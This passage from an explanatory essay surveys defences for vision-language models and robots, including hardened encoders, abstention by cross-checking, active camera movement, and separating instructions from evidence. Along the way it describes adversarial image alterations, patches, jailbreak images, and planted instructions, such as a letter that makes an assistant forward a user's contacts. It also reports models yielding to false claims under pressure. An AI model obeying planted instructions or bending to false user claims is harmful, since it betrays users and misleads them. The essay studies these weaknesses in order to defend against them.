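Extra time helps people resist adversarial alterations, but it doesn't always remove the effect. When both available answers were wrong, the alterations swayed the quick answers of Elsayed and colleagues' participants but had no significant effect on their slow ones. In a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with altered photographs and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledge that the alterations may have hidden useful parts of the animals.

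A model that reasons for longer still works from the same encoded image unless it can process the image again, whereas people get new information as they move their eyes around a scene. In Watanabe's experiment, extended thinking didn't eliminate answers consistent with the illusions, and it made the models' choices follow the misleading cues more closely.

People can also test what they perceive by acting. Someone who lays a ruler beside the Müller-Lyer lines learns that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. Someone watching the McGurk film can close their eyes and hear "ba". In both cases, the action corrects the mistaken belief without removing the illusion. A robot could make similar checks by moving its camera or touching an object, but a chatbot given a single uploaded picture usually can't.

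A person also needs a reason and enough time to check. Most people never measure the lines on a page, and a driver passing an altered road sign may see it only briefly.

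## Defence experiments: what robust perception requires

Engineers can give a machine several senses, as people have, but whether this makes it safer depends on how the machine combines its inputs.

### Why extra channels can help or hurt

Suppose that a system has three channels, such as a camera, a microphone and a text feed, and that an attacker can fool each one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. With only one channel, the attacker would succeed 20% of the time. With three, success depends on how many of them the attacker has to fool:

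| Channels the attacker must fool | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 − 0.8³ | 48.8% |
| At least two | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.2³ | 0.8% |

The same three channels can more than double the attacker's chances or divide them by 25, depending on how the system combines them. An assistant that obeys instructions from any source is the most vulnerable, because one planted picture is enough to compromise it, no matter how well it handles text. A robot that moves only when all its sensors report a clear path is the least vulnerable. People who expect perception to make models safer often have something like the robot in mind, while attack papers mostly test something like the assistant.

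The 0.8% figure also depends on the channels failing independently. If a single trick fools all three at once 10% of the time, and each fails independently with probability 1/9 the rest of the time, each channel still fails 20% of the time overall. But the chance that all three fail rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%. Attackers look for shared weaknesses like this, which are likely when developers reuse the same encoders and train on similar data.

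An attacker who controls several channels can also alter them together. *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* (Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen, 2024) points out that most defences for models like CLIP protect only the image. Its method replaces important words in a caption with similar ones that fit the picture less well, alters the picture to weaken the match further, and trains the model to match the two anyway. The paper reports that this works much better against combined attacks than training on altered images alone. It is less clear how much attackers gain by combining, since in the experiment with hateful memes, altering both the picture and the text did little more damage than altering either one.

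Waseda and colleagues also show why it is hard to check whether a picture and a text agree. The same photograph can fit both "a man with glasses" and a longer description that mentions his orange hat. A checker that treated every difference between descriptions as a conflict would constantly raise false alarms. Training on several accurate descriptions of each picture made their models more robust, and descriptions generated from the picture helped more than rewordings of the original caption.

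A system that requires all its channels to agree usually refuses to answer or stops when they disagree. If fooled channels all give the same wrong answer, the attacker in the example gets that answer accepted only 0.8% of the time but causes a disagreement 48% of the time. Stopping hardly matters for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it may be what the attacker wants from a delivery robot crossing a road. A majority vote would keep the robot moving when one channel fails, but it would accept wrong answers 10.4% of the time.

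### Encoders trained on altered images

The most direct way to make perception robust is adversarial training. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the model's average error on the worst change an attacker could make:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

Here x is a picture, p a question about it, y the right answer and L the loss. For each picture, the inner search finds a small change δ that greatly increases the loss. The training step then adjusts the weights so the model gives the right answer despite the change.

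Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested what this does for a complete vision-language model. They rebuilt LLaVA around several image encoders and attacked each version with full knowledge of its weights. The table shows average scores for captioning and for answering questions about pictures. The attack was the strongest they used and could change pixel values by up to 8 brightness steps. The caption score measures how closely a model's captions match people's and can exceed 100.

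| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP, hardened afterwards (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Hardened on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Hardened on captioned web images | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with further adversarial training inside LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

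The model built on ordinary CLIP failed almost completely under attack, even though CLIP had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Learning to connect pictures with words evidently gives very little protection by itself, and the protection came instead from training on altered pictures.

Training an image encoder on captions seems to help its robustness carry over to a language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that learning from images and text together matters more than scale. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because the encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet was also smaller and had trained on far fewer images. Two versions of a larger encoder provide better evidence. Both were adversarially trained on captioned images, but one then had further adversarial training on ImageNet, where each image has only a category label. That version's caption score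 under attack averaged 32.9, compared with 44.2 for the other. Training on category labels alone may have made the encoder discard details that a language model needs.

FARE is weaker because it keeps the hardened encoder's vectors close to those of the original CLIP, so that developers can insert the encoder into an existing model. This limits how much the encoder can change. Training the whole of LLaVA around a different encoder avoids the limit but takes more work and computation.

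Adversarial training can also hurt performance when the encoder isn't already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under the strongest attack. With a hardened encoder, the same training helped, but only if they kept the encoder fixed and adjusted the parts that process its output. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

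Hardening the model reduces its everyday accuracy less than the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy would suggest. The version hardened on captioned images lost about four points on captions and under three on questions. Its accuracy on questions about words in pictures fell from 42.9% to 39.0%. It also became slightly worse at identifying whether an object was in the picture, with its F1 score falling from 86.4 to 83.4. Even after hardening, the model kept less than half of its normal caption score under attack. A perfect score under attack may not be a sensible target, since some alterations also change what people see in the images.

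Malik and colleagues report that their hardened models also produced much less toxic text in response to jailbreak images, although they had no training against jailbreaks. This supports the view that the altered panda worked partly by misleading the encoder. Hardening wouldn't help against a harmful request drawn as legible symbols.

A defence that needs less computation is to add random noise to each picture before the encoder processes it. The attack depends on a precise pattern of changes to the picture, which noise can disrupt while leaving the visible objects intact. In LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, noise raised the similarity between the internal vectors of altered and unaltered pictures from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means they point the same way. The model's performance under attack rose from almost nothing to about that of the hardened models, even when the attacker knew about the noise.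 But Malik and colleagues say the benefit doesn't hold against an attacker who has full access and adapts completely to the defence. Warning the model that the picture might be altered helped very little.

### Checking one network against another

A model could also compare two interpretations of an input and decline to answer when they conflict. Multi-Shield, a system presented in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025), does this. An ordinary image classifier chooses a label, such as "parrot", and CLIP separately chooses the label whose short description best matches the image. The system answers only if the two labels agree.

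The table shows four of the 22 tested combinations of classifier and dataset. A result counts as safe if the system gives the right answer or abstains. In the last column, the attacker knows about the check and tries to make both networks give the same wrong label.

| Classifier and dataset | Safe without the check | Safe with the check | Share abstained | Safe against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
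| Hardened, ImageNet | 10.3% | 88.7% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| Ordinary, Caltech-101 | 0.3% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary, STL-10 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 17.2% |

The rise from 10.3% to 88.7% came mostly from the system learning to abstain when its answers were unreliable, rather than from better perception. It abstained on 78.7% of the images and correctly identified only 10.0%. Abstaining is very useful if a person can take over, but much less so if the system has to work alone. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working would already have succeeded on most images.

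The check worked well against an attacker who didn't know about it, because changes built to fool the classifier mostly didn't transfer to CLIP. CLIP itself wasn't robust, and a direct attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The Caltech-101 result shows that fooling both networks with one image is harder than fooling either alone, but on the hardened ImageNet classifiers the check added only 4.5 to 7.1 points against an attacker who knew about it.

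The text is a fixed list of labels and provides no new evidence about the picture, although Villani and colleagues describe the method as adding multimodal information. Both networks receive the same pixels, so one alteration can reach both. A better test of cross-checking would use separate sources, such as a camera and a depth sensor, or a scan and the patient's earlier results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's warning about the overlay on the surgical video comes closer to this.

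Like safety training, abstaining has a drawback when nobody is attacking. On ImageNet, the check lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 7 to 8 points, because the system sometimes abstained when the classifier was right.

### Representations closer to the brain's

If people are hard to fool because of how their brains represent a scene, a model with similar representations might also be harder to fool. Shah, Singh and colleagues (*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, 2026) tested for this link in 12 open models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters. Using photographs that eight people had viewed in a brain scanner, they measured how well each model's image encoder predicted activity in several of the viewers' visual areas.

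The researchers then made 6,400 false claims to each model about pictures it could see, such as that a dog in plain view wasn't there. If the model disagreed, they pressed it again. Models whose encoders better predicted activity in early visual cortex, which responds to edges and positions, tended to accept the claims less often. The correlation was −0.441, so the measure accounts for about 19% of the variation between models. When the researchers randomly shuffled the scores, the correlation was at least as negative 7.1% of the time, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

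The link was strongest, at −0.597, for claims that a visible object was absent. Shah and colleagues consider this fitting because such claims directly contradict the image. But this was the only one of 30 comparisons to pass the usual 5% threshold, and one or two would be expected to pass by chance. It was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The scoring is a bigger problem because every claim was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score without using the picture. SmolVLM-500M, the most resistant model, agreed with none of the first claims and gave in to only 3.7% after pressure. It may have relied on the pictures or just tended to disagree. The smaller SmolVLM gave in 98.6% of the time, although its encoder predicted early visual activity almost as well (0.329 against 0.350). Three other models accepted exactly 80.7% of the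 first claims, which may mean their answers depended more on the wording than on the images. Adding true claims to the test would show which models were using the picture.

The study doesn't show that brain-like representations cause resistance. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest score for matching early visual cortex but still gave in 73.1% of the time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a good encoder isn't enough if the language model agrees too readily. They propose training an encoder to match early visual cortex more closely and then testing whether the model gives in less. That experiment would also show how much the change reduces accuracy, which their comparison of finished models can't show.

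They made the false claims in text and left the pictures unaltered, so the result concerns stable judgment under pressure, not resistance to altered images. On altered images, they cite a 2025 study of 118 vision models by Hoak and others. It found that models more closely aligned with people tended to be more robust, but the relationship was complex and depended on how the researchers measured alignment. The recordings from a monkey's visual system are another reason for caution, because individual neurons were also easy to mislead.

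### Looking again from another angle

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns attached to an object to make a model misidentify it. The defence is based on the idea that a person who isn't sure what they are looking at can step to one side.

The system has a perception model f and a second model π that moves the camera. At each step t, it combines the new view oₜ with its previous estimate of the scene, bₜ₋₁, to produce an answer yₜ and a new estimate:

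(yₜ, bₜ) = f(oₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The second model uses bₜ to choose a movement aₜ, which leads to the next view. Yang and colleagues trained it by trial and error, rewarding movements that made the answer more accurate and less uncertain over several steps. A patch has to keep fooling the system as its angle, size and position in the picture change, while the real object's shape stays consistent across all the views.

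An earlier version, *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), chose each movement for what it would reveal immediately. According to Yang and colleagues, this often took the camera back to places it had already been. It also required calculating the effect of every movement through a simulator, which is rarely possible in the real world. The later version was meant to solve both problems by planning several steps ahead and learning by trial and error.

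Yang and colleagues report that the new version reduced attack success by 95% across tasks that included recognising objects, identifying faces and detecting objects for self-driving cars. If that is a relative reduction, a patch that worked 80% of the time would now work 4% of the time. They also report that accuracy without an attack stayed the same or improved, and that the defence worked on unfamiliar patches and on attacks designed with the defence in mind. This is the strongest result here for grounding in the sense that matters to Harnad and Manheim, because the system acts and uses what it observes to correct itself.

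A defence that relies on extra views takes time and needs a camera that can move. A car approaching a junction at speed gets new views as it moves, but it can't circle a road sign. The extra views also aren't fully independent, because the same patch appears in most of them. A patch that fools the model from every angle the camera can reach would defeat the defence.

More views also don't help when the system has understood a message correctly. The printed sign telling GPT-4o's vehicle to proceed had the same wording from every angle, and GPT-4o had already detected the vehicle in front.

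### What a test of predictive world models would need

Moving the camera improves a system's estimate of what is in front of it now. LeCun's claim that a planner could be safe by design also depends on predicting the result of each action, and prediction can make a small error in perception much larger. If each predicted step enlarges an error by 20%, after ten steps the error is about 6.2 times its original size (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Taking a new picture and replanning after each step would limit this growth, unless the attacker had altered the new picture too.

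Even without an attacker, a planner tends to choose plans whose danger it has underestimated, because it picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally dangerous and the planner's estimates of their danger have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit. The plan that looks safest will typically seem about 3.2 units safer than it is. Searching more plans makes the problem worse, and an attacker who can influence the estimates could exploit it.

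The experiments by Yang and colleagues bear on only part of LeCun's claim. They show that a system can use its own movements to reduce uncertainty, but the tasks tested recognition, and no guardrail had to prevent a harmful plan. A direct test would give a robot a task and a rule, such as never moving its arm within 20 centimetres of a person. Researchers would alter what the robot's camera records and count how often it broke the rule. They would run the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, on a robot model that goes straight from images to actions.

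The experiment should record why the planner failed. If the person disappeared from its estimate of the scene, the problem was in perception, and a hardened encoder or a second view might fix it. If the planner had located the person but predicted that the arm would miss, the fault was in the world model. If it had predicted the collision and gone ahead, the guardrail cost was too low. LeCun's design lets researchers separate these failures, which is harder in a model that turns pictures directly into movements. This would be an advantage even if both robots broke the rule equally often.

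### Keeping instructions separate from evidence

Better perception wouldn't have protected the user whose assistant forwarded their contacts because a letter told it to.

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that this kind of weakness comes from the ability that makes language models so useful. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, but the contents of a prompt can still teach them a task. Someone might give a model several English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence:

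(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₖ, yₖ), x

When a prompt contains examples of text translated into French, the model infers that it should translate the next input into French too. This in-context learning lets one model do many different tasks without retraining. But an attacker's text also becomes part of the context, so it can steer the model too. Millière concludes that developers can't easily remove this weakness without severely reducing what the models can do.

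His argument is about text, but it also applies to models that take images, because images become part of the context too. Grounding therefore doesn't avoid the problem and gives attackers another way to exploit it.

The trade-off now looks less severe than it did in 2023. Anthropic's browser tests showed that models that all learn from context differ enormously in how often they obey planted instructions, and that some highly capable ones almost never do. Chang and colleagues' separate judgment step made models ignore nearly all misleading signs while following nearly all helpful ones. These results come from particular tests, some of which developers ran on their own products. Millière's conclusion is still plausible in a weaker form. Training can make it rare for a model to obey the wrong source, but it is hard to guarantee that this never happens as long as instructions and evidence enter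 the same computation.

A stronger separation limits what the model can do after it has read something untrustworthy. For example, one model could see only the user's request and decide on the steps, such as summarising the letter and showing the result. A second model would read the letter but have no access to email or contacts. If the letter contained a malicious instruction, the second model might write a bad summary, but it couldn't forward anything. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

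Strictly separating instructions from evidence would block some legitimate instructions that arrive as evidence, such as a letter from the bank that a user wants an assistant to act on, or a road worker's sign that a car has to obey. A looser separation could let the assistant suggest an action and ask the user to approve it, although people who approve fifty harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests. Separation also doesn't establish whether the evidence is true. A false report that no sponge remains inside a patient could mislead a surgeon even if the model that read it had no power to act.

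Refusals need a different kind of training, because the harmful request in a jailbreak usually comes from the user. The experiments with images, speech and boxes suggest that developers should train the model on harmful requests in every form it can receive or answer, along with harmless requests that resemble them, so that it doesn't refuse those too. This training doesn't require the model to understand the world better.

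### Which defences need grounding

The defences protect against different failures, and only some of them depend on perceptual grounding.

| Defence | Kind of robustness it serves | Need for grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened encoders | Resistance to altered images, including jailbreaks that mislead the encoder | Needs images, but the protection comes from training on altered ones |
| Cross-checking with abstention | Resistance to altered inputs and false reports | Needs a second source of evidence, which could be text |
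| Brain-like representations | Possibly stable judgment when a user denies what is in the picture | Needs vision, and the benefit is unproven |
| Looking again | Resistance to patches, and probably tolerance of poor views | Needs both perception and action |
| Separating instructions from evidence | Keeping to the user's instructions | None |
| Refusal training in every modality | Keeping to safety training | None, beyond examples in each modality |

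Hardened encoders mostly repair a weakness that vision introduced, since a model that takes no images doesn't need them. A text-only model would need cross-checking and looking again as much as a robot would, because these defences can give a system evidence it wouldn't otherwise have. For example, a camera can show that a report about a scene is false, and a second view can show that the first was misleading.

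Looking again also raises Manheim's dilemma about letting a model act before anyone can trust it. The dilemma is mild for a camera that turns on its stand, since looking around rarely hurts anyone, but more serious for a robot that pushes an object to find out what it is.

A product may need several of these defences at once, because one doesn't make up for the absence of another. A household robot with a hardened encoder and a movable camera might correctly identify every object in the kitchen, but if it treats all writing as instructions, a note on the fridge could still make it unlock the front door.
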